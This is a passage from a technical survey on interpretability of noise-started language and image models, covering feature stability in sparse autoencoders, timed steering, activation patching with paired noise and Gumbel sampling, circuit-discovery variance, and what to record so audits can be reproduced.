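The high numbers at the end include already visible words, which are easy to predict. At positions that were still masked, agreement in the last block rose from 3.6% to 53.1%. The two small models formed their predictions gradually over layers and steps. In the large ones, predictions became readable abruptly, at layer 22 in Dream and layer 26 in LLaDA.

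MDLM's lens worked only when it included the model's adjustment for the current noise level. Without that adjustment, agreement never exceeded about 8%, so a researcher would have concluded that the intermediate states contained almost no information.

Broader properties of a text, such as topic and sentiment, can form much earlier than its words. Zhou and colleagues generated 5,000 texts per model, kept those that clearly had a given topic or sentiment, and tracked the average activation of the matching features. In MDLM, topic features reached half of their growth by step 22 of 1,024, and sentiment features by step 232. In Dream, all the growth came in the last quarter of the run. So a good time to intervene in one model can be far too early or too late in another.

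They used these curves to set the steering strength. They split the run into blocks b, measured the share f of feature growth in each, and gave each block the weight

w_b = f_b / max(f)

If 71% of the growth falls in the first block and 7% in the next, the first block is steered at full strength and the next at about a tenth of that. The table compares this adaptive schedule with constant steering, with results averaged over sentiment, topic and style. Control is measured by a classifier's confidence that the text has the intended property, and a language model rated fluency from 1 to 5.

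| Model | Control, constant | Control, adaptive | Fluency, unsteered | Fluency, constant | Fluency, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 89.5% | 89.1% | 2.32 | 2.06 | 2.15 |
| SEDD | 97.7% | 89.1% | 2.23 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 95.0% | 84.8% | 3.56 | 2.56 | 2.97 |
| Dream | 99.5% | 98.8% | 3.75 | 2.05 | 2.21 |

Adaptive steering damaged the text less, but in SEDD and LLaDA it also reduced control by about ten points. When the two methods achieved equal control, adaptive steering produced better text in 82% of comparisons, which is good evidence that timing matters. The case for using sparse features at all is weaker in Dream, where adding the difference between the average activations of two classes of text achieved 95.5% control with a fluency of 2.96.

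The timings are averages over many runs. For three of the models, 25 to 200 suitable texts were enough to reproduce the full schedule closely, while LLaDA usually needed 100 to 500. The average is therefore stable, but it may not match any single run if the topic forms early in some runs and late in others, as in the two-valley example.

### Following features through time in image models

Researchers have tried several ways to account for the denoising step when training dictionaries on image diffusion models. The simplest is to train one dictionary on activations from all steps, as SAeUron (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) does for a single block of layers. Each feature then has the same direction at every step, so a researcher can follow it through the run. With separate dictionaries for each step, the researcher would first have to match features across dictionaries.

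A shared dictionary has to handle activations whose typical size and average change between denoising steps. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) does this by giving the encoder the current step as an extra input. It also uses one dictionary for four blocks of the image model SDXL, with a small adapter to align each block's activations. This dictionary left 40% of the variance unexplained, compared with 49% for separate dictionaries made for a one-step version of the model, and needed about a quarter as many parameters.

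Shared features made it possible to track concepts through the network. Features for a train or a horse were active in an early block at first, then faded as other features became active in a later block. A concept can therefore persist through a run while different features represent it at different times.

A different problem is that neighbouring steps are so similar that a dictionary spends most of its features on content carried over from one step to the next. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, remove that content first. They fit a linear prediction of each activation from the one before and keep only the error:

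rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

For a single number with W = 0.9 and b = 0, each value is predicted to be 0.9 times the previous one, so the sequence 10, 9, 8.1 leaves errors of zero. If the next value is 12.29 instead of the predicted 7.29, the error is 5, which marks the step where something new happened. The method then joins the initial activation and the errors from five later steps into one long vector and trains a single autoencoder on it, so each feature is a pattern over the whole run.

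In Stable Diffusion 1.5, this dictionary explained 31% of the variance in the errors, compared with 18% for one trained on the raw sequence, but it reconstructed the activations themselves less well (47% compared with 58%). The method suits finding when something entered the run, while a raw dictionary is better for describing everything present at a given step. Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through generation and could identify the step where this happened from the few features that changed most.

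The text studies already use the simplest of these ideas, since their dictionaries cover all masking rates. Adapters like Lei and Yao's could let one dictionary cover Huginn's four repeated layers, whose states differ even after they settle. The prediction method should also suit Huginn, which updates a continuous state for a set number of passes. The method is harder to apply to masked text, because a position's activation jumps when a word replaces the mask, and to samplers that stop after a varying number of steps. It also can't be used to intervene during a run, because it needs the complete run to compute any feature.

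### Running the same prompt with new noise

The table shows which tests the four diffusion studies ran. A dash means that the test isn't among a study's main results.

| Study | Same prompt, new noise | Meaning and causal effect | Retrained dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | — | Feature descriptions; steering with single features | — |
| Zhou and colleagues | Only as averages over runs | Effect sizes at five noise levels; steering with groups of features | — |
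| Lei and Yao | Overlap between lists of features | Removing concepts from images | — |
| Yeung and colleagues | — | Locating a prompt switch; steering | — |

Only Lei and Yao directly tested whether features hold up under new noise. For each of eight kinds of object, they ranked features by how much more active each was on prompts with the object than on matching prompts without it, and kept the top ten. When they repeated this on the same prompts with new random seeds, about seven of the ten features were the same, an overlap of 0.525 (shared features divided by the total number of distinct features in the two lists). Ranking the features on two separate halves of the prompts gave a higher overlap of 0.811.

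The dictionaries for the one-step model did better with new seeds, at 0.737, or about eight and a half features out of ten. Lei and Yao think differences caused by the noise build up over 50 steps. This is plausible, but the two setups also differ in their image models and dictionaries. Lei and Yao now average their rankings over several seeds, which makes the rankings more reliable but can't show whether a particular feature will be active on the next run.

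Zhou and colleagues' steering results give some indirect evidence about causal effects. For Dream, they generated 20 texts from each of 10 prompts. Control averaged 98.8%, so at most 2.4% of the texts could have scored below 50%, and the steering must have worked on nearly every draw. LLaDA's average was 84.8%, which would allow up to 30% of texts to score that low. Both results are for groups of 20 features per layer, so individual features in a group could still be unreliable.

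### An invented example with 20 draws

Suppose a researcher runs the prompt "The capital of France is" 20 times on a diffusion language model, each time from a different noise draw, and finds the France feature active at a late step in 18 runs and at an early step in 7.

For the late step, the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. The researcher can claim that the feature is active on most draws for this prompt, but not on all of them. Even if it had been active on all 20 draws, it could still fail on one draw in ten. If the feature is just as active on prompts about Italy or football, its reliability is not evidence that it represents France. For this reason, Lei and Yao exclude features that are active more than 90% of the time on unrelated prompts.

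By the late step, the draft may also contain the word "Paris", and the feature could just be responding to that word. The researcher could compare draws where the word has already appeared with draws where it hasn't, or suppress the feature and see whether the answer changes.

The interval for the early step runs from 15% to 59%, so the researcher can claim that the feature is sometimes active this early, but not that it is active in fewer than half of all runs. The feature is clearly less common at the early step than at the late one. If it were equally common at both, a difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, no matter how many of the 7 runs are also among the 18.

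Even if all 7 runs with the feature active early are among the 18 with it active late, that would not show that early activity leads to late activity. The feature is missing at the late step in only two runs, so this overlap would occur 41% of the time if early and late activity were unrelated. Testing for a link requires either many more draws or an intervention that switches the feature on early. All of these claims concern one prompt, and claims about prompts on France in general would need many prompts with several draws each.

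### Whether a retrained dictionary finds the feature again

The best measurements of how features depend on the tool seed come from GPT-2, an ordinary language model without starting noise. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the initial weights. For each feature i in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other N = 95 dictionaries contained a feature pointing in a similar direction:

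pᵢ = (number of dictionaries with a match) / N

Two features match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees between them. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears at least 95% of the time and unstable if it reappears at most 5% of the time. They found that 52.2% of features were stable and 9.8% were unstable. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8%.

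The share of unstable features depended heavily on the autoencoder's design. It was 5.3% with 32 active features instead of 64. An older design, which used a penalty instead of fixing the number of active features, reduced the share to only 0.3% but reconstructed the activations less well.

Unstable features were active less than half as often as stable ones, and removing them harmed the model's predictions much less. Many responded to fragments of words, while stable features more often responded to phrases or broader ideas. This general pattern could mislead an auditor, because a rare feature can have little effect on average and still matter on the few prompts that concern a safety audit.

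A feature that doesn't reappear may still reflect something real. Two arrows at 0 and 90 degrees span the same plane as two at 50 and 140 degrees, but the arrow at 0 degrees has no match within 45 degrees in the second pair. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different dictionaries filled much the same region of activation space, even though the individual directions differed. In such cases a researcher can make claims about the region but shouldn't name a single direction in it.

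Readable descriptions can't replace this test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features reappeared, but automatic descriptions could still score highly. The text diffusion studies also use TopK autoencoders, so some of their features probably depend on the autoencoder's seed, though we can't estimate how many from the GPT-2 percentages.

In a noise-started model, a feature can also fail to reappear because the recorded activations came from different noise. To separate this effect from that of the tool seed, a researcher can record the same prompts twice, with different noise draws, and train several autoencoders on each recording, each with its own tool seed. Autoencoders trained on the same recording differ only because of the tool seed, while those trained on different recordings differ because of both the seed and the noise. If features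 match 75% of the time within a recording and 60% of the time between recordings, the 15-point drop comes from the noise.

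## Finding circuits when each run has its own noise

Even if the France feature is active on every noise draw, different components may produce it on different runs, because a network can often compute the same thing in more than one way. Activation patching can find those components, but when a model starts from noise, each measurement applies to only one prompt and one noise draw.

No published study appears to have repeated a circuit search on the same prompts with new inference noise. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) describes mechanistic research on masked diffusion models as "still emerging". The methods therefore have to come from work on ordinary models, whose circuits vary a good deal even without starting noise.

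### An effect for each prompt and draw

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two directions of activation patching. The clean run uses the original prompt, and the corrupted run uses a version without the relevant information. Putting a component's activation from the corrupted run into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Patching in the other direction tests whether it is sufficient.

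For a noise-started model, the definition of an effect needs the noise draw ξ as well as the prompt x:

Y(x, ξ) = probability of "Paris"
S(c, x, ξ) = Y(x, ξ) − Y(x, ξ, with component c patched)

A single noise draw may not be enough to describe an attention head's effect. Patching the head might lower the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.2 on one draw, an effect of 0.7, and from 0.9 to 0.8 on the next, an effect of 0.1.

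In a recurrent model, the effect also depends on which passes the researcher patches. If each pass shrinks differences to 80% of their previous size, only 0.2% of a change made on pass 4 remains at pass 32. An important head could therefore show almost no effect when patched on one early pass, because later passes use the intact prompt to undo the change. Patching the head on every pass avoids this problem.

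### Three patching designs

The patched activation comes from a run with its own noise, so the researcher has to decide how the two runs' noise should relate.

| Design | Run that receives the patch | Source of the patch | What the effect reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired noise | France, draw 1 | Italy, draw 1 | The change of country |
| Independent noise | France, draw 1 | Italy, draw 2 | The country and the noise together |
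| Starting state only | France, draw 1 | Starting state of France, draw 2 | The noise alone |

In the simplest case, an activation is the sum of a prompt part and a noise part, and the output depends on it linearly. Suppose changing the country shifts the output by 0.6, and the noise part gives the output a standard deviation of 0.3. With paired runs, the noise cancels and the effect is 0.6 on every draw. With independent noise, the average effect is still 0.6, but single effects vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.42. Real networks aren't linear, so pairing won't cancel the noise completely, and even the averages can differ between the two designs.

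The natural default for finding a circuit is to pair the two runs by giving them the same random numbers. The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that each position in one run can share its random numbers with the matching position in the other. The researcher repeats the paired comparison with new noise to check that the result holds on other draws.

Patching between runs with independent noise is useful when we add a control that patches in activations from the same prompt on a different draw. If the paired effect is 0.7, the independent effect is 0.65 and the control effect is 0.05, the component carries information about the country in a form that works across draws. If the control effect is also 0.7, mixing activations from two draws is enough to break the run, and we can't conclude anything about the country from the independent effect.

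The third design measures how much the noise changes the output. In Huginn, replacing the starting state of every token reproduces the second run, so the difference between the two runs' outputs is the total effect of the starting noise. To trace how the noise reaches the output, the researcher can use the control patch on one component at a time. If patching a head moves the output most of the way from the first run's answer to the second's, that head is passing on much of the noise. In DiffusionGemma, this test replaces the first canvas and leaves all later random numbers unchanged.

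### Sampling with the same Gumbel numbers

If the model samples its tokens, a patched run may give a different answer because of the patch or because of new random numbers. Always taking the most likely token removes the ambiguity, but it also changes how the model normally runs. The *Gumbel-max trick* keeps the sampling and makes its randomness reusable. For each token v in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a uniform random number u between 0 and 1, turns it into a Gumbel number g, and adds it to the token's score ℓ:

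g_v = −ln(−ln u_v)
chosen token = the v with the largest ℓ_v + g_v

Adding an independent random Gumbel number to each token's score and choosing the highest total selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. Suppose "Paris" has a score of 3.0 and a Gumbel number of 0.1, while "Lyon" has 1.5 and 1.2. "Paris" wins by 3.1 to 2.7. A patch that lowers the score for "Paris" to 2.8 doesn't change the choice, but one that lowers it to 2.4 makes "Lyon" the winner. Since the Gumbel numbers are the same in each run, the patch must have caused the switch.

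Reusing an ordinary random seed is less reliable than sharing Gumbel numbers. Many samplers divide the range from 0 to 1 among the tokens according to their probabilities, then pick the token whose part contains a single random number. If tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the number 0.55 selects C. If a patch moves 0.1 of probability from D to A, the same number selects B, even though the probabilities of B and C haven't changed. With shared Gumbel numbers, C would still beat B, and only A could replace it.

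*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) uses the trick to work out how a particular sentence would have read after an intervention on the model. It also shows how to infer suitable Gumbel numbers for existing text, so the original run need not have saved them. Comparing the original and counterfactual texts showed that common intervention techniques had considerable side effects on the text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) changes the score that a prompt requests for a piece of student writing, then replays the recorded numbers to keep the new version close to the original.

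DiffusionGemma would need about 67 million Gumbel numbers for each denoising step, one for every vocabulary token at every position. Saving them all is impractical, but a generator can recreate them from a label that combines the seed, the step and the position. The random tokens that refill rejected positions need to be generated the same way. If they come from one running sequence instead, a patch that causes one extra rejection shifts every later random number in that sequence, and the two runs are no longer paired.

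Sharing Gumbel numbers keeps two runs comparable only until their texts differ. There are also other ways to pair runs. Any valid pairing gives the same average effect over many draws, but the pairing can affect which individual answers change. It is therefore safer to claim that a patch lowers the chance of "Paris" by 20 points than to claim that a particular run would have said "Lyon".

### How much of the variation comes from noise

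With several draws for each of several prompts, the variance of an effect splits into a part between prompts and a part between draws:

Var(S) = Var over prompts of (average effect on that prompt) + average over prompts of (variance between draws)

Suppose a head has effects of 0.9 and 0.7 on two noise draws for prompt A, and 0.3 and 0.1 on two noise draws for prompt B. The averages are 0.8 and 0.2, each 0.3 away from the overall average of 0.5, so the variance between prompts is 0.3² = 0.09. Within each prompt, the effects are 0.1 from their average, so the variance is 0.01. The noise therefore accounts for 10% of the total variance of 0.10. This head matters much more for prompt A than for prompt B, whichever draw is used.

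These figures describe only the four measurements. Estimating the split for all prompts and draws requires correcting for the small sample, which gives a variance of 0.02 between draws and 0.17 between prompts, so the noise share is 10.5%. With only two prompts, either figure is very rough.

A second head might have an effect of 1 on half the draws and 0 on the rest, for every prompt. Its average effect is also 0.5, but its variance is 0 between prompts and 0.25 between draws, so all of the variance comes from the noise. The two heads would tie in a ranking by average effect, although the second never has an effect near 0.5.

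The second head may matter only in runs that enter one basin of attraction, or another head may perform the same function instead on half the noise draws. Grouping the runs by answer helps distinguish these explanations. If the head matters in only half of the runs that end in "Paris", the model probably has two ways to reach that answer.

A circuit found on a single draw would include the second head half the time. If every head in a circuit behaved this way independently, two single-draw circuits would share only about a third of the heads that appear in either. Five draws are usually enough to notice the problem, since they would all give the same result only 6% of the time.

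### Attribution at a fixed point

If the repeated updates settle at a fixed point, a researcher can calculate the effect of a small change in the input without following every pass. Let z be the state, x the input and f the update. At the fixed point,

z* = f(z*, x)

A small change in x affects z* directly, and also indirectly because z* feeds back into the update:

dz*/dx = (∂f/∂z)(dz*/dx) + ∂f/∂x

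Collecting the terms with dz*/dx gives

dz*/dx = (I − ∂f/∂z)⁻¹ ∂f/∂x

where I is the identity matrix and both derivatives are taken at z*. For Huginn, z would be the internal states of all the tokens and x the embedding from the prelude.

With f(z, x) = 0.8z + 0.5x, the formula gives 0.5/(1 − 0.8) = 2.5. Adding up the input's contributions pass by pass from a fixed start converges to the same value. The first pass adds 0.5, and each later pass adds 0.8 times what the previous pass added. The total is 1.48 after 4 passes and 2.43 after 16.

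The starting state doesn't appear in the formula. If two runs on the same prompt start from different noise but reach the same fixed point, every quantity in the formula is the same, so the attribution is too. A researcher who confirms that the runs reach the same fixed point needs to compute this attribution only once per prompt.

This no longer works when the draws have different endpoints. Suppose an input x acts on the earlier two-valley example as follows:

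f(z, x) = 1.4z − 0.4z³ + 0.1xz

At x = 0, the fixed points are still 1 and −1. The derivative is 0.125 at 1 and −0.125 at −1, so the same input pushes the state up in one run and down in the other. Averaging the two derivatives gives zero, which would wrongly suggest that the input has no effect.

The formula also doesn't apply to states that orbit or drift, or to models that add fresh noise on every pass. If the model stops before its state settles, the formula gives the attribution for a state the run never reached. If each pass keeps a fraction q of a difference, the feedback multiplies the direct effect by 1/(1 − q). That factor is 5 for q = 0.8 and 100 for q = 0.99, so when convergence is slow, a tiny error in q can change the result a lot.

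Even where the formula is exact, it covers only small changes. Replacing "France" with "Italy" is a large change that may move the state to another basin, so patching is still necessary. The formula also combines all the passes, so it can't show whether a head's effect came from pass 3 or pass 10.

### Circuits vary even without starting noise

Most transformers have far too many connections, or *edges*, to patch one by one for every prompt. EAP-IG, a widely used method, estimates their effects from gradients. It moves the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt x₀ to the clean prompt x₁, and calculates how sensitive the output is to each edge at every step. The score for an edge with activation a is

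score = (a(x₁) − a(x₀)) × average gradient along the way

The method averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the edges with the largest absolute values.

Paired noise matters here for another reason. If the two prompts start from different noise and the method also interpolates between those starting states, it passes through unusual states. The midpoint of two independent Gaussian vectors has only about 71% of the normal length.

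In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) treat an edge's effect as a random variable even in an ordinary model, because it depends on the choice of prompt and corruption. They measured exact effects in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the average. With EAP, a faster gradient method that EAP-IG builds on, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

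They then repeated circuit discovery on 100 resampled versions of each dataset, for three tasks and three models. The overlap between circuits, measured by the Jaccard index (shared edges divided by all distinct edges), averaged 0.56, so two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. Overlap was 0.79 with newly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased ones. The last figure is not quite comparable because they didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, where the model matches a verb to its noun.

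Changing the method could matter even more. In one Llama model, changing how EAP-IG combined scores and replaced activations left an overlap of only 0.09 with the median circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest an overlap of 0.8 under resampling as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also tested circuits under different amounts of Gaussian noise, which they added to the token embeddings to create corrupted prompts. This noise is unrelated to the noise from which a model like Huginn starts its computation.

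Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced some of the instability of EAP-IG to its formula. EAP-IG averages the gradients with equal weight on every step, even if an activation changes almost entirely in one step. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each step's gradient by the activation's change in that step. For example, suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there, and the gradients are 1 and 3. EAP-IG gives a score of 2, while CEAP gives 1 because nothing changes during the second step. On new samples of prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

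They give a different explanation for the effect of rephrasing. In GPT-2 small, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb prompts with various sentence templates. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. The model seems to handle the same task in different ways depending on the template, so a better scoring method can't remove this variation. Different noise samples on a single prompt could produce similar groups, and comparing every pair of single-run circuits would reveal them.

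A third kind of variation was mostly harmless. Researchers often judge a circuit by its *unfaithfulness*, |1 − Q_circuit/Q_model|, where Q is the change in output between the corrupted and clean prompts. If the full model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the unfaithfulness is 20, even though the two changes differ by only 0.20. In a model that starts from random noise, Q_model may be close to zero for some noise draws, so the difference between Q_circuit and Q_model is worth reporting too.

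An overlap of 0.56 between circuits from two noise draws is not strong evidence that noise changes the circuit if new prompts with the same noise also give 0.56. In that case, a similar amount of variation arises without any change in the noise.

### Different circuits that do the same job

A model may work the same way even when there is little overlap between the circuits found in it. Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated tokens and then A B C, and has to predict D. They sorted words into four frequency bands, from rare to common, and added a mixed control. They built three datasets for each of these five conditions and extracted a circuit from each dataset in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75 circuits.

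Two circuits from the same frequency band had an average overlap of 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.39 in the largest. The overlap between circuits from different bands was 0.01 to 0.03 lower. The circuits' edges made them look specialised for rare or common words.

Tests of what the circuits do gave little support to that interpretation. Edges found for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81–97% as much as on their own. Only 1–2% of those edges reappeared in all three datasets. In every model except the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect real differences in small transformers trained to use two separate mechanisms.

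The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words scored 92% on more common ones, but those found on more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to size, since the circuits for rarer words contained more edges. The reply to the instability results is still strong for this task, though smaller circuits may leave out edges that harder inputs need.

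*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), by contrast, found evidence against assuming that different circuits are equivalent. It varied choices such as the corruption, the size threshold and the prompt wording for one task in one model. The circuits were more stable than random ones of the same size, but agreement in how they functioned was close to chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.01, where 0 means chance agreement). Random seeds weren't the main problem. Researchers therefore have to test for equivalence each time.

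The test used by Makou and colleagues can easily be applied across noise draws. A researcher finds a circuit on each of 20 draws and runs every circuit on all 20, giving 400 scores. If a circuit works as well on other draws as on its own, the differences between its edges and those of the other circuits matter little for that behaviour. If the circuits fall into two groups, and each circuit works only on draws from its own group, the noise probably determines which of two mechanisms the model uses. The test should keep only the selected edges, because keeping every outgoing edge of a selected component would hide such a difference. Makou and colleagues found that keeping them all could raise a circuit's accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

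Keeping the effects as numbers avoids some of the instability caused by choosing a cutoff. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, calls a complete list of average edge effects a *soft circuit* and compares lists by rank correlation. He applied this to a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on 64 kinds of addition problem, with one to eight digits in each number. The problems formed about five families at a correlation threshold of 0.6 but only one at 0.4, so the number of mechanisms depends partly on how much similarity the researcher requires. Researchers could group noise draws in the same way by computing a soft circuit for each one.

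### What a retrained model has in common with the first

Even a circuit that holds on every noise draw has been found in only one set of weights. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) measured how well attention heads reappear when only the training seed changes. They trained 50 copies of each small architecture and 5 copies of each version of GPT-2 small. For each head, they found the head with the most similar attention patterns in the same layer of each of the other copies, measured by cosine similarity, and averaged the similarities.

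In a typical eight-layer model, heads in the first layer matched almost perfectly (a score of about 1.0), while the score in layer 5 fell to about 0.70. The middle layers of deeper models were less stable, and longer prompts made the matches worse. In the deeper layers, unstable heads tended to be more important than other heads in the same layer. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that keeps weights from growing too large, improved stability considerably. The residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads.

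These scores may somewhat overstate similarity. Taking the best match out of eight heads raises the score even when none of them does the same job, and two heads can attend to the same words but pass on different information. Comparing noise draws requires no matching, because the weights are the same and a head can be compared with itself. If a head's patterns on two draws had a similarity of only 0.70, the noise would be changing them about as much as retraining changes the patterns in the least stable layers of a small model.

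The general location of a computation may be easier to reproduce than the individual heads involved. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced how two separately developed masked diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, retrieve facts. In both, attention at the subject of the sentence had a large effect in the first few layers, while the masked position had the larger effect near the last layer. In Dream, the effect at the subject was about 0.25 in layers 0–5 and close to zero from layer 6 onwards. These results are averages over 432 cases, so they are evidence of where the models usually retrieve facts, but not of where they do so in every run.

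### Circuits before and after conversion to diffusion

Developers sometimes build a masked diffusion model by continuing to train an ordinary language model. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares circuits before and after this conversion for Dream, which was built from Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA, which was built from LLaMA-2-7B.

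They used four tasks. The first two can be solved from the preceding words, while the last two depend on constraints across the whole text:

- **Indirect object identification**: completing a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to" with the right name.
- **Greater-than**: giving a year later than one mentioned earlier.
- **Countdown**: combining given numbers into an expression that equals a target.
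- **Semantic infilling**: filling a gap so that it fits the words on both sides.

For each pair and task, they selected 500 problems that both models solved and kept the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores in each model. They also computed each circuit's average layer, weighting each layer by its total score. The table converts their Jaccard indices into approximate numbers of shared edges.

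| Task | Qwen → Dream, shared edges | Average layer | LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA, shared edges | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 320 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 160 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 100 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 60 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Semantic infilling | 370 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The important computation moved about 9 to 12 layers earlier in both pairs on the two tasks whose constraints span the whole text. Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves more of the old mechanism when the preceding words are enough to solve the task. The layer depths support this conclusion better than the shared edges do, because Dream kept more of Qwen's edges for semantic infilling than for identifying indirect objects.

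Removal tests showed that the selected parts matter. On the indirect-object task, removing the edges that Qwen and Dream share cut accuracy to 28%, while removing the same number of other edges left it at 92%. On Countdown, removing important early components lowered the diffusion model's accuracy from 91% to 35%, compared with 89% after the control removals.

The exact edges were less stable than the average layer. Corrupting the indirect-object prompts differently raised the number of edges shared by Qwen and Dream from about 320 to 560. On the greater-than task, increasing the denoising steps from two to four reduced the shared edges from about 450 to 290 but barely changed the average layer. The size of the shift for semantic infilling is uncertain, because Dream's average layer was 3.8 with the three steps used in the main comparison but about 10.6 with two or four.

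Within a diffusion run, more than 70% of the selected components stayed the same from one step to the next, while the edges between them changed more. This is consistent with the model using mostly the same parts throughout but connecting them differently as the text fills in. The selection of problems also limits the results, since both models solved only about 20% of the Countdown problems.

Kong and colleagues paired the noise by using the same masked positions and denoising schedule for each clean and corrupted pair. They computed confidence intervals by resampling the prompts but didn't repeat the analysis with new mask draws, so the intervals don't include variation from inference noise. The indirect-object task had little of this noise because the model filled one masked position in a single step.

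### Repeating the search with new noise

A study of circuits across noise draws would need to examine individual runs as well as the average across runs. If each of 500 prompts has its own noise draw, the average score for a head already covers 500 draws. A head with an effect of 1 on half of all runs and 0 on the rest would have an average effect of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.02. Repeating the search with new noise would find this head again almost every time, although it does nothing in half the runs. The average circuit can therefore be stable even when individual runs use very different circuits.

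The following design separates the two levels:

1. **Search the whole dataset with paired noise.** Repeat the search 20 times with new noise and the same prompts, then 20 times with new prompts and the same noise seeds. Comparing the overlaps shows which change matters more.
2. **Measure effects on individual runs.** For perhaps 50 of the prompts, patch the leading components on each of 20 draws. Split the variance for each component and plot its effects, so that a mixture of 0s and 1s is visible.
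3. **Run every circuit on every draw.** Use draws that played no part in finding the circuits, and report the worst results as well as the average.
4. **Repeat one search with nothing changed.** This gives the smallest difference to expect in the other comparisons.

The first step is practical for models of this size. Kong and colleagues needed less than 10 GPU-hours per model to extract and analyse circuits, so 40 searches at that rate would take less than 400 GPU-hours.

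## Reporting an audit that others can reproduce

Another researcher can reproduce an audit of a noise-started model by *replaying* the exact run the auditor examined, to check the measurements, or by *resampling*, which means drawing new noise to see whether the result still holds. A fixed random seed helps only with replaying.

In *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran LLaDA-1.5, a masked diffusion model, ten times with the same seed and ten times with different seeds. The same-seed runs gave identical answers. The different-seed runs had almost the same average accuracy on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physics, but any two disagreed on about 12% of the answers. An auditor who had only repeated one seed, or only compared average accuracy, would have called the model stable.

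Changing the seed had no effect on HumanEval, a programming test, as expected for a masked model that always takes the most likely tokens. The PIQA answers varied because they came from likelihood estimates averaged over 128 random samples.

### What a replay needs

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Weights and code | The exact version of each, including the sampler |
| Prompt | The tokens themselves, with any system prompt |
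| Noise | The random numbers, or the generator, its version and its seed |
| Steps | How many passes or denoising steps the run took |
| Sampling schedule | Temperature, unmasking order and any noise added later |
| Stopping rule | The thresholds, and the step at which this run stopped |
| Precision | The number format for the weights and for the calculations, which can differ |
| Hardware and batch | Chip type, number of chips, software version and batch size |
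| Interpretability tool | Its settings and its own seed |

Saving the noise itself is safer than saving the seed, because the same seed can produce different numbers on another device or software version. Huginn's starting states for 1,000 tokens take about 10.6 megabytes at two bytes per number, and DiffusionGemma's first canvas takes about a kilobyte. Recording the generator and its labels is enough for DiffusionGemma's later random numbers.

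A setting that seems unrelated to the noise can also change it. When Fang and colleagues varied one setting at a time for LLaDA-1.5 on PIQA, a different number format changed 0.6% of the answers between two runs, and a different type of chip changed 0.8%. Changing the batch size, which is the number of random samples the model processes at once, changed 12.3%, about as much as a new seed. The batch size probably affected which random samples the model drew, even though the seed was the same.

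### Differences that remain with the same random numbers

Ordinary language models have no starting noise, so they show how much rounding alone can change results. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four of these models with *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most likely token. They tested each model on 12 setups, combining two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation across setups on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems. BF16 (bfloat16) and FP16 are 16-bit formats, and FP32 is a more precise 32-bit format.

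| Model | Accuracy, BF16 (points) | Accuracy, FP16 (points) | Accuracy, FP32 (points) | Answer length, BF16 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.6 | 6.0 | 0 | 9,349 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 211 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0 | 119 |

With only 30 problems, 9.2 points is slightly less than three of them. The first two models write long chains of reasoning, which gives small errors more chances to affect the answer.

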